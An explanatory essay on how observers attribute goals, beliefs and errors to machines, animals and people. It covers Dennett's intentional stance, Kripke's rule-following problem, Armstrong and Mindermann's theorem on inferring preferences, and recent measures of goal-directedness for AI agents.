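A footnote in "Real Patterns" describes a disagreement that Dennett had discussed in "The Abilities of Men and Machines". Two people agree exactly about what a device will do, but they interpret it as different Turing machines. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are the errors. Dennett says the question of which Turing machine it really is has no answer.

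A much simpler device shows how this can happen. Suppose a box receives two digits, each 0 or 1, and prints one digit. It prints 0 when it receives two 0s, and 1 when it receives a 0 and a 1. When it receives two 1s, it alternates between printing 1 and 0. One engineer says the box is a faulty OR gate, which should print 1 if at least one input is 1. Her colleague says it is a faulty exclusive-OR gate, which should print 1 if exactly one input is 1. After a hundred trials with two 1s, each engineer has counted fifty errors, and each counts as correct the outputs that the other calls errors. Unlike Brown and Jones, they have nothing to bet on, because they always predict the same digit.

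A third engineer might say that the box is supposed to alternate and has never made an error. Dennett rejected a similar description of his poor chess players, that they make three illegal moves a game because they are following a rule that permits three. But the players would presumably admit to an illegal move if someone pointed it out, while the box has no way to indicate which digit it was supposed to print.

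The American philosopher Saul Kripke had raised a related problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He asked what makes it true that someone who says "plus" means addition rather than "quus", a function he invented that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. One possible answer is that the person is disposed to add, much as an adding machine is. Kripke replied that a real machine can handle only numbers up to a certain size, so its behaviour doesn't settle which function it computes beyond that. Its gears may also slip and make it print wrong sums, but those sums couldn't count as wrong if the machine's function were simply whatever it prints.

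It is circular to define a machine's function as the one it would compute if it never malfunctioned, because an observer has to know which function the machine is meant to compute before deciding which outputs are malfunctions. If the 0s that the box prints for two 1s are malfunctions, it would be an OR gate without them, but if the 1s are malfunctions, it would be an exclusive-OR gate.

Kripke thought that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on its designer's intentions. If a different designer had wanted the gears to slip, the same machine would be working perfectly. But this can't answer his question about what people mean, because something also has to make it true that the designer meant addition and not quus.

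Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero gave a more detailed account of machine errors in *Miscomputation* (2013). Engineers describe a computer system at several levels, including what it is supposed to do, the design, the algorithm and the running machine. An error is a failure of one level to match what another requires, and a hardware malfunction is only one kind. If a chess program is supposed to search four moves ahead and a programmer types "three", the machine correctly carries out the wrong instructions. This explains how Deep Blue could have a bug without any damaged parts. The account doesn't refute Kripke, since someone still has to supply the specification. An order form for an OR gate would settle the engineers' dispute about the box, but without one the levels give them nothing to compare it with.

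### A goal, its opposite or no goal at all

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) states the problem mathematically. A policy describes a person's behaviour by specifying what they would do in every possible situation. A reward function represents the person's goal by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner turns the reward function into the policy, and contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. The observer knows the policy and has to work out the reward function and the planner.

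"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) first proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. The policy alone therefore doesn't rule out any goal.

The losing capture from the earlier chess example shows how different the possible explanations are. The capture is really worth −5.0, but it looks better than the other two moves to a player who stops searching too soon. Suppose the player always makes the capture in this position. All five of these explanations fit:

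| Explanation | Value of the +1.0 move | Value of the +0.8 move | Value of the capture | How the player chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly pursues a goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | Highest value |
| Perfectly avoids the opposite goal | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lowest value |
| Has no goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always captures here |
| Wants to win but misses the danger | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0, as it looks | Highest apparent value |
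| Wants to lose but chooses backwards | −1.0 | −0.8 | −2.0, as it looks | Lowest apparent value |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate, because an observer can construct them mechanically from any policy. The goal in the first row is to do whatever the player does. The player in the last row wants to lose but always picks the move that looks worst for losing, so they make the capture because it seems to win a pawn.

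Warning the player about the danger is a good test in practice, but it can't eliminate any of the five, because a policy already includes what the player would do after a warning. If the player switches to the +1.0 move, an observer can keep the first row by giving that move the highest value whenever there has been a warning. The player with no goal would have a habit of switching after warnings. The player in the last row would now see that the capture helps to lose the game, and so would avoid it.

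The theorem holds even when the observer knows the entire policy and how each action changes the situation, which is much more than real observers know. More observation therefore can't solve the problem. The theorem also allows any planner, however bizarre, and this assumption is easier to question. In the studies of ordinary goal inference, the observer began with a list of goals and a model of how agents go wrong, which excluded nearly all planners before the observer saw any actions.

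Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to someone who wants to help the player but doesn't know the player's goal. Whatever the helper does, there is some possible goal for which the loss is at least half the largest loss possible. This describes only the worst case, and that goal may be very unlikely.

### Is the right explanation the simplest?

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of something. They argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right planner and reward function.

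Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the shortest program that reproduces all of a player's moves takes 10,000 bits. An explanation of the moves consists of a planner and a reward function, and applying the planner to the reward function produces the moves. If the instruction to do so takes 20 bits, every explanation must take at least 9,980 bits, because otherwise the explanation and the instruction would together form a program shorter than 10,000 bits. The explanation that the player has no goal takes 10,000 bits for the program that describes the player's habit and perhaps 20 more to state that every reward is zero. Its total of 10,020 bits is at most 40 more than the shortest possible explanation, and the other two degenerate explanations are also very close to the minimum.

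This part of the argument and the result about opposite goals are both proven, provided that the programming language can express such basic operations briefly. Reversing both the goal and the way of choosing takes only a few extra bits, so "wants to lose but chooses backwards" is almost as simple as "wants to win but misses the danger".

The conclusion that simplicity favours the wrong explanation also requires the right one to be much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture, with mostly informal arguments. One is that human biases are complicated. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to state the size of every such effect.

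But the explanation in which people have no goals must also include these sizes, because it has to reproduce what people pay. It leaves out only which influences on the price are errors, for example that paying more because of the digits is a mistake and paying more for better chocolate isn't. The conjecture is therefore plausible only if specifying which influences are errors takes many extra bits.

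The shortest way to reproduce a chess program's moves may well be to describe how it values positions and how far ahead it searches, and to say that it plays the best move it finds. An explanation without a goal would have to include all of this and then add that the program has no goal. A common way to turn lengths into probabilities is to halve the probability for every extra bit. If the explanation with a goal took 9,990 bits and the one without took 10,020, the goal would then be about a billion times more likely. If the explanation with a goal took 10,500 bits instead, the one without would be favoured by a far larger factor. Nobody knows which explanation is shorter for human beings.

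Even when simplicity favours an explanation with a goal over one without, it may not distinguish the goal from its opposite. The descriptions of the two goals differ in length by only a few bits, and which is shorter can depend on the language they are written in. If the language's basic search instruction finds the lowest number, "chooses the lowest value" is a simpler rule than "chooses the highest value".

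Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Adding a penalty for calculation time doesn't exclude the player with no goal, since carrying out the habit takes about as long as producing the moves. Limiting the length of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because one of the two is very short in each degenerate explanation. Requiring the two to be of similar length would exclude these three explanations, but an observer could satisfy that requirement by treating the player as having no goal in half of all positions and as a perfect maximiser in the other half.

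*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a blog post by Armstrong, connects the theorem with Dennett's intentional stance. One reader objected that the opposite goal is only a trick of notation. Like Davidson, the reader compared preferences to temperature. We could write temperatures so that hotter things have lower numbers, and this wouldn't make anything colder. Likewise, if "reward" is only a name for whatever number the planner deals with, a player who minimises the opposite of winning wants to win. The reader thought that people plainly do prefer some things to others, and that the many possible reward functions show only that there are many ways to represent these preferences.

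The objection works if the reward function is used only to predict the moves. But it also affects how people help. A friend will point out the danger if they believe the player wants to win, but keep quiet if they believe the player wants to lose. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong contrasts this with physics, where it makes no practical difference which of two theories is right if they will always make identical predictions. Two views of what someone wants can also make identical predictions forever, yet lead to opposite conclusions about how to help.

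Armstrong concludes that preferences are an interpretation, not a fact about the person. People share an instinctive way of interpreting each other, so their judgements feel like observations. He thinks an artificial intelligence could predict human behaviour perfectly, conclude that humans are fully rational, and not be wrong. This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that a person's policy alone does not determine the goal. Other facts about the person, such as what happens in the brain, may help to determine it.

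### Weighing every interpretation

The explanations in the table fit everything the player would do, but some interpretations fit only what has already happened. Brian Tomasik gives an example on his website Reducing Suffering, using a small Turing machine with three squares of tape. Five numbers describe the machine's condition at any moment: one for each square, one for the internal state and one for the position of the head. An observer could pick any five gas molecules, note their positions at three moments, and declare that each position stands for the number needed at that moment. Under this interpretation, the gas has carried out three steps of the program.

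The philosopher David Chalmers objected to interpretations like this one. In the passage Tomasik quotes, Chalmers argues that a system implements a computation only if its changes of state are reliable. The gas happened to pass through the right positions, but it would have done something else if a draught had disturbed it. Chalmers also requires that the system would have followed other branches of the program given different inputs. An observer could use a similar scheme to read a game of chess into the gas, but the gas wouldn't respond to a new move.

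Chalmers's condition rules out a huge number of bad interpretations, but it can't settle the dispute over the box, because the engineers agree about what the box would print in any circumstances. A strict version of the condition also makes errors hard to describe. A box that prints the wrong digit half the time isn't reliably an OR gate, so under the strict version it isn't an OR gate at all and hasn't failed as one. If the box only has to be reliable under normal conditions, someone has to say which conditions are normal, and this brings back Kripke's circle.

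Requiring that a system would respond correctly to inputs it never receives also has an odd consequence. Tomasik imagines running a program on one input and then deleting every branch that the input doesn't use. The shorter program performs nearly the same steps on that input, but on Chalmers's view it implements a different computation. Tomasik therefore holds that meeting such conditions counts in favour of an interpretation but isn't required.

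Many candidates remain however an observer chooses. McAllister points out that a row of measurements can be written as the sum of any pattern of the same length and a remainder. The numbers 3, 5, 4, 6 are the pattern 3, 4, 5, 6 plus the remainder 0, 1, −1, 0, but they are also the pattern 4, 4, 4, 4 plus the remainder −1, 1, 0, 2. Any other four numbers could be the pattern, so there are infinitely many ways to divide the data into pattern and noise.

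McAllister adds that noise has causes too. Astronomers who studied starlight from the ground used to ignore the dark lines caused by ozone in the atmosphere, but those lines carry information about the ozone. He concludes that the difference between pattern and noise depends on what a researcher wants to know. This is a good reason not to treat every departure from a pattern as an error, since the ozone lines were noise to the astronomers but weren't mistakes. To call a chess move a mistake, an observer needs to identify a goal that the move fails to serve, as well as a pattern that it doesn't fit.

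Tomasik proposes to keep all the interpretations and give each one a weight. His purpose is to judge which physical systems have feelings and how much they matter, but the method applies to any computation. In one version, the weight comes from Bayes' rule:

weight of a computation and its interpretation ∝ P(physical behaviour | computation, interpretation) × P(computation, interpretation)

The last term is larger for simple computations and interpretation schemes, and the other is larger for those that predict the physical behaviour in detail. The scheme for the gas molecules gets very little weight because it needs a separate instruction for every molecule at every moment. The engineers already knew that the two main readings of the box were about equally good, and the method gives them about the same weight because their rules are about equally short and predict equally well once the observer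 adds the alternating errors.

Tomasik himself worries that the method may favour bare physics. The laws of physics, together with the exact starting state, predict everything a deterministic machine does. A chess interpretation is much shorter, but it leaves something unpredicted at every move. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to state, plus 3 bits per move to record what it fails to predict, while the physical description takes a million bits and leaves nothing to record. After about 333,000 moves, the physical description has the shorter total. This happens much sooner if the observer also has to account for the exact voltages. An observer who applied the method to a long enough record would conclude that the machine is computing the laws of physics, and could no longer say that it had made a bad move.

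Penalising slow calculations would help the chess interpretation, because tracing every voltage takes far longer than looking for a good move. But the right penalty depends on how much time the observer has. Dennett would have accepted this, since he thought observers choose between patterns for practical reasons.

### Design history and inner mechanism

Designers' records can settle what an artefact was for, but its purpose may change. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Dennett described a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. If it accepts a worthless metal disc of the same size and weight, it has made an error. Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where it also accepts a local coin, the quarter-balboa. If the new owner chose the machine because it accepts these coins, accepting one is no longer an error, and accepting an American quarter may be, even though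 nothing inside the machine has changed. Before anyone has decided what the machine is now for, there may be no right answer about which coins it accepts by mistake.

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that natural selection can determine what counts as an error in living things, which have no designer. In "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox" (1990), she discussed male hoverflies, which turn at a particular angle to intercept passing females. Flies inherited this way of turning because it helped their ancestors to mate. A fly that turns any other way has therefore made an error, even if every fly alive today does the same.

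This answers Kripke directly, because the standard comes from history and not from what the fly is disposed to do. It is less helpful when the history fits two standards. A toad that fills itself with metal pellets may have mistaken them for food, or it may have correctly detected small moving things. Where toads evolved, snapping at small moving things also caught food. Millikan could reply that the snapping survived because it fed the toads, which makes the pellets a mistake. Dennett thought that evolution often leaves no definite answer to such questions. A person's goals are even harder to settle this way, because nobody's ancestors were selected for a goal as specific as collecting spiders in Nevada.

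The engineers could also open the box. If they found an ordinary OR circuit and a loose wire that interrupts it every second time, the colleague who called it an exclusive-OR gate would have good reason to concede. But they might find only a switch that changes position whenever two 1s arrive, with no part that looks like a fault. Fodor expected the brain to be more like the box with the loose wire, while Dennett expected something closer to the box with the switch.

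Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show the value of looking inside an agent. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice decides to call, which ends the hand. If she wants Bob's money, she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, she has judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

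If Alice were a computer program, a reader of the code could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are above or below one half. The code provides information beyond the policy, so the theorem doesn't rule this out. But the reader has to trust that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that. A programmer could have swapped the labels, and a brain has none. To find out what a signal in Alice's brain stands for, a researcher would have to see when it occurs and what it makes her do, which also takes some interpretation. Examining her brain would still give the researcher much more evidence, and may eliminate many explanations that her moves alone couldn't. Fodor and Dennett disagreed about whether it would leave only one.

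### Assumptions about typical errors

An observer who already knew how someone goes wrong could infer much more about their goal from their behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) makes this point in terms of the theorem, arguing that an observer who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward function. This holds for many ordinary failings, including the short-sightedness that Chan and colleagues studied, but not for all planners, because one that ignores the goal reveals nothing about it.

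An observer can't learn a person's failings from observation alone. The observer also needs premises about what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". They compare this with David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these premises. Grandy's principle of humanity, under which observers expect others to make the mistakes they would make themselves, is one attempt to state these premises.

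In the chess example, a few modest assumptions let the observer infer the player's goal. Assuming that players care about the result of the game and not about particular moves excludes the player whose only goal is to do whatever they in fact do, and the one who perfectly avoids doing the opposite. Assuming that players care about some result excludes the player with no goal. The remaining alternative is a player who wants to lose but chooses backwards. To exclude it, the observer can assume that a warning usually helps people get what they want. If the player then gives up the capture after a warning, the observer can conclude that the goal was to win.

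The assumptions may still be false. A player might care more about making beautiful sacrifices than about the result, or become nervous after a warning and play worse. But the observer can investigate these specific doubts by relying on other assumptions that seem safer. Armstrong and Mindermann were hopeful about this kind of research. They saw promise in a method that first treats a person as a Boltzmann agent and then adjusts the planner to fit systematic errors. The result depends partly on this starting point, which provides an initial division between goals and mistakes.

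Observers can't rely on shared assumptions to identify errors when people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's work on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of decision theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one side. An observer could count either the earlier or the later answer as the mistake. Asking these participants wouldn't settle it, because their judgement depended on whether they had heard the argument.

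## When should an observer stop attributing goals?

An observer who can't tell which of a system's actions are mistakes can stop attributing goals to it and predict it from its program or wiring instead, which may be easier. In 1971, Dennett described how people come to do this with a chess computer. They start by assuming the computer is highly rational, and lower their estimate whenever its play reveals a flaw. If they find enough flaws, though Dennett didn't say how many, they stop relying on its rationality altogether.

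### Corrections that make prediction harder

Assuming that a chess program wants to win lets an observer predict many different moves. The program should move its rook out of danger, recapture when it loses a piece and advance a pawn that can become a queen. Suppose the program leaves a rook where a bishop can take it, and does the same in later games. The observer can add the assumption that it overlooks attacks by bishops. But the observer can then no longer safely infer that the program will move a rook because it is in danger, without first checking which piece is attacking.

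Corrections can also conflict. Suppose the observer has learned that the program usually overlooks attacks by bishops and usually protects its queen. If a bishop attacks the queen, these two corrections give opposite predictions. Attributing the goal of winning doesn't resolve the conflict, because the observer already knows that the program sometimes fails to make the moves that winning requires. This fits Dennett's remark that prediction becomes "more and more cumbersome and undecidable" as the flaws accumulate.

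Someone who reads the program might find that it checks only three squares along each diagonal. From that fact alone, they can predict that the program will miss a distant bishop but detect a near one, whichever piece is under attack. The design stance is now simpler and more accurate, at least for this kind of move. The observer can still use the goal of winning to predict the program's other moves.

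An observer can estimate roughly which corrections are worth making by counting bits, as with the bar-code frames. Recording an unexpected move takes about five bits when there are thirty legal moves, so a correction that takes 50 bits to state saves that many after predicting about ten otherwise unexpected moves. A belief that the observer invents to explain one move never saves as many bits as it takes to state.

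Dennett's sign that an interpretation is failing is a chain of beliefs like Ella's supposed belief that the bullets were chocolates. The first belief might be worth keeping if it also predicted the system's later behaviour. If each belief explains only the one before it, the observer should give up the interpretation.

Dennett also gave a reason to move to the design stance that applies even when a program has no flaws. Explaining its good moves by its wish to win takes its intelligence for granted. He called this taking out a "loan of intelligence", which a theorist must eventually repay by showing how parts that understand nothing produce intelligent behaviour. A psychologist or programmer may therefore want to leave the intentional stance even when its predictions are perfect, though an opponent who only wants to know the next move has no such reason to leave it.

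### The price of explaining the noise

*Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation* (Champagne, 2013) compares Churchland's hope for neuroscience with Dennett's defence of simpler, noisier patterns. On the "long route", a scientist records every part of a system and deduces what it will do. If the record is complete and the laws don't change, the prediction is as reliable as the record. On the "short route", the scientist predicts from a general pattern and accepts some errors.

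Champagne compares two text messages about what someone is doing. A message giving the position and velocity of every particle in her body would be enormous. "She's sitting in the kitchen" is short, but nobody could work out the positions of the particles from it. The long message contains everything in the short one, so anyone who wants a complete account should prefer it, however long it is. Champagne thinks that Churchland wanted a complete account, and that Dennett was unfair to treat Churchland's position as only a hunch about future research.

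He replies on Dennett's behalf that no science works this way. Astronomers use Newton's laws, which compress the record of each planet's path by leaving out most of the details. Neuroscientists likewise describe a neuron without listing its atoms. If leaving out details disqualified beliefs, it would disqualify neurons too.

Noise alone doesn't make beliefs unscientific, but that doesn't show that beliefs and desires are the best way to compress human behaviour. Neuroscience might find another description that is just as short and makes fewer errors. Dennett accepted this possibility and offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet on it. A prediction also has to be made in time to be useful. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick at them, but tracing the light to the eye and the signals through the nerves would take far longer than the brick's flight.

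When an observer should stop attributing goals to a system depends on the observer's purpose as well as the system. Someone who will play one game against a program has little reason to study its code, but for a company that will run it in a million games, preventing one common error may justify months of work.

### What does a thermostat lack?

Dennett was willing to apply the intentional stance to a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be at a certain temperature and "believes" that it is too cold. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) calls this too permissive. Chemistry is more general and more precise than talk of beliefs and desires, so Bennett wanted a reason for such talk beyond our ignorance of the chemistry. He proposed a "unity condition", under which intentional concepts are legitimate only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common.

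Bennett imagined a water animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so an observer doesn't need to say that the animal wants food. Another animal might run after one meal, climb to a second and swim to a third, using smells in one case and sounds in another. All these situations have in common is that the animal can do something to get food, and all the movements share is that they tend to get it.

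An ordinary thermostat fails the condition because one rule covers everything it does. It closes a switch whenever the temperature falls below a certain point. Bennett accepted that a thermostat resembles an animal with goals, but thought the resemblance too slight to justify attributing beliefs and desires to it. A machine that kept a room warm by shutting windows, drawing curtains or lighting a fire, depending on what had made the room cold, would come closer to meeting the condition. He treated the justification as a matter of degree, though for some things there is none at all.

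A chess program can be weak and still meet the condition. Suppose a program looks three moves ahead and chooses the line that wins the most material. It may retreat a knight in one position, give up a pawn in another and move its king in a third. Only what the program can gain from these moves explains all three. A program that always captures the first piece it can, and otherwise plays the first legal move on its list, follows a rule that doesn't involve winning or gaining anything. The observer should stop attributing the goal of winning to the second program, even if it sometimes beats the first.

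The first program's code is also a single short rule, but under that rule, the program compares what different moves lead to. A description of the rule therefore still refers to outcomes, rather than connecting one kind of position with one kind of move.

Bennett's condition would be useless if it required animals always to succeed, so he required only that the situation resemble others in which the same behaviour would get food. An animal that usually catches flies might snap at a piece of bark blown past by the wind. If it also hunts flies in other ways and ignores bark at other times, the observer has reason to say that it wanted a fly and made a mistake. Likewise, if a chess program loses by taking a pawn that was a trap, its efforts to avoid losing in other positions are evidence that it didn't mean to lose. This method requires a variety of behaviour to compare, but not a designer's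 records or an evolutionary history.

### Agent or device?

The unity condition doesn't provide a number. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a test that gives the probability that a system is an agent. They described a device by a rule that connects inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it tries to achieve. If the two are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

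P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons, while the possible devices could respond only to the square in front of them and their own last move. Both kinds could be unreliable. An agent took a best step towards its balloon with some fixed probability and otherwise took another step, and the test averaged over all error rates from 0 to 100 percent.

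Suppose a triangle takes 20 steps, each in one of four directions, and only one direction is best for reaching the red balloon each time. It takes the best step 15 times. If we assume that it wants the balloon and average over all possible error rates with equal weight, the probability of its exact path is about 1 in 79 million, compared with 1 in 1.1 trillion for a triangle moving at random. The goal therefore makes the path about 14,000 times more likely, despite five errors.

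The table shows what happened when the researchers compared agents with devices. The odds come from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | 270 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | More than 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
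| Set off for one balloon, then went to another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient journey gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because it was longer and the balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule. For the journey with two destinations, the goal description was better than the device description only when the researchers allowed agents to change goals instead of assuming a single fixed goal. An observer can therefore stop attributing goals too early if the goals they consider are too simple.

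The test's result for a consistently incompetent agent depends on what kind of errors the agent makes. If the triangle in the 20-step example never took the best step, its path would still be about 15 times more likely under the goal than at random, because the average includes agents that nearly always err. With only two directions, an agent that always went the wrong way would fit the goal exactly as well as one that always went the right way. But in the agent model, errors are independent of each other. If a triangle always makes the same wrong turn at a wall, a device rule can predict this turn when the agent model can't, so the test may favour a device even if the triangle's other moves serve a goal.

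The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. A device with a map of the whole grid could copy an agent's route. Orseau and colleagues point out that if devices can be any computer programs, some of them will contain a planner. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about people with no goals. Penalising long calculations would make such devices less likely, but the agent description isn't penalised for its planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal, though an observer can't tell from watching the system whether that is the right choice.

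A thermostat can be seen as a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple. The two kinds of description differ much more in length for the network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. An observer could reasonably attribute a goal to the network, which can play well even though it only reacts to the board and doesn't search ahead.

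### How far does a goal beat chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with chance instead of with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, begins by listing every average level of success that a system with the goal could achieve. For each level, the observer takes the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the model assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. For a single decision, this gives the Boltzmann model. The observer then finds the level that best predicts the actual behaviour and calculates:

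score = average of log P(action taken | goal and competence) − log(1 ÷ number of possible actions)

Their example is a mouse that finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two choices, and one that ignores the cheese scores zero.

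The score is another version of Dennett's saving in bits. Measured in bits, the two mice score 0.28 and 1.

Occasional random errors lower the score gradually. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent had to reach a square without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it off course. As they increased the share of random moves from 10 to 90 percent, the score fell towards zero. The score also fell for perfect agents when the researchers enlarged the target, because more behaviours would then succeed by accident. A low score can therefore mean that the task was easy rather than that the agent lacked a goal.

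A system that always fails at a goal gets the maximum score for that goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, because an observer can predict its behaviour perfectly by reversing the choices that would get it the cheese. The researchers mention giving a negative score to anything that does worse than chance. The observer would then know that the mouse avoids cheese, but not whether it dislikes cheese or wants it and always turns the wrong way.

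Systematic weakness produces stranger results. Suppose a chess player wants to win but always falls for traps that lie more than three moves ahead. He faces ten positions, each with one winning and one losing move. His score for the goal of winning depends on how many positions contain such a trap, even though neither he nor his goal changes. With a trap in one position, he plays nine winning moves and scores 0.53 bits per move. With traps in five, he scores zero. With traps in all ten, he scores one bit, the maximum, because he behaves exactly like someone trying to lose. If every trap looks good three moves ahead, the goal "be ahead after three moves" earns him the full bit in all three cases.

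The measure treats thermostats no more strictly than Dennett does. A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm gets the maximum score for controlling the temperature. Bennett and Orseau's team ask whether a simple rule would predict the same behaviour, but the measure doesn't include that test. It does exclude goals that a system can't affect, so a clock that strikes at sunrise scores zero for making the sun rise.

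When the observer doesn't know the goal, the method searches a set of possible goals for the one with the highest score. If the set includes goals about the system's own actions, any system that never acts at random can get the maximum score, because its goal could be to do whatever it does. The researchers avoid this by scoring only goals about the results of actions, such as where the cheese ends up. But someone still has to choose which results to include, and if the mouse cares about something the observer never measured, its score may be misleadingly low.

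### Allowing for weak abilities and false beliefs

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate poor ability from lack of effort by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. Full use scores 1, random performance scores 0 and worse-than-random performance scores below 0. An agent that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows. Unlike the earlier tests, this one doesn't penalise an agent for consistent incompetence. The observer must already know the agent's task and have a separate estimate of its abilities. A score above 1 shows that the estimate was wrong.

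*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges agents by their internal beliefs as well as the true situation. By this standard, Dennett's computer, which had recorded a bishop on the wrong square, could get credit for choosing the best move for the position it had recorded. An observer who examines beliefs may therefore be able to keep an interpretation that would fail on results alone.

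All of these tests still depend on the observer's choices. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) holds that whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference. It suggests that the intentional stance could provide a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, though its account of frames is still informal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) finds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many different ways. *Math for AI safety* (September 2026) still treats a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as unfinished work.

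These conclusions are less damaging to Dennett's position than they may seem. Champagne quotes him as saying that the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free, but the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". Observers can choose which goals, devices and results to compare, but not which description then predicts best.

### Will the same goals predict behaviour in new conditions?

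Dennett used an imaginary mouse to show why attributing goals can predict behavior better than rules about movement when conditions change. Someone trains the mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food, then moves the bar an inch further away. An observer using a law about the mouse's movements predicts that it will take four steps and jab its nose into empty air, while one who thinks it wants food predicts a fifth step.

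An observer can also predict every choice correctly and still attribute the wrong goal. Suppose a lamp is above the cheese in every trial, and the mouse always runs to the lit side. "It wants the cheese" and "it wants to be near the lamp" both get the maximum score of 0.69. If someone then moves the lamp to the empty side, the two goals lead to opposite predictions. More trials with the lamp above the cheese would make the observer more confident without making either goal more likely than the other.

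MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure records only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the conditions where the observer applied it. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if they make different first moves and so spend the rest of their time in different surroundings. The researchers suggest that deliberately changing the conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones that merely accompany them, but leave this to future work. Moving the lamp would be a test of this kind, though it would leave other differences untested, such as the smell of the cheese or the colour of the dish.

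*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a 2025 proof that errors in an agent's picture of the world, and shifts to unfamiliar conditions, strictly limit what an observer can infer about the agent's goals. The paper notes that experiments can in principle identify a goal under strong assumptions. The observer must be able to see everything relevant and design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal perfectly in all of them, which assumes what the observer wanted to find out.

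An observer therefore needs some reason, besides past success, to expect that attributing the same goal will work again. Bennett asked why anyone who has seen an animal run, swim and climb for food should expect it to dig for food when it has to. Each earlier episode might depend on a separate mechanism, and it might be a coincidence that they all led to food. Bennett answered that evolution may have kept a collection of mechanisms because they got food for the animal's ancestors, or that the animal may be able to learn which movements bring food. In either case, the digging has the same explanation as the running.

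A chess program's search can also give an observer reason to expect sensible play in positions that have never occurred, if it compares the results of moves in any legal position. A program that has memorised good replies to a million positions gives no such reason, even if it has played those positions just as well.
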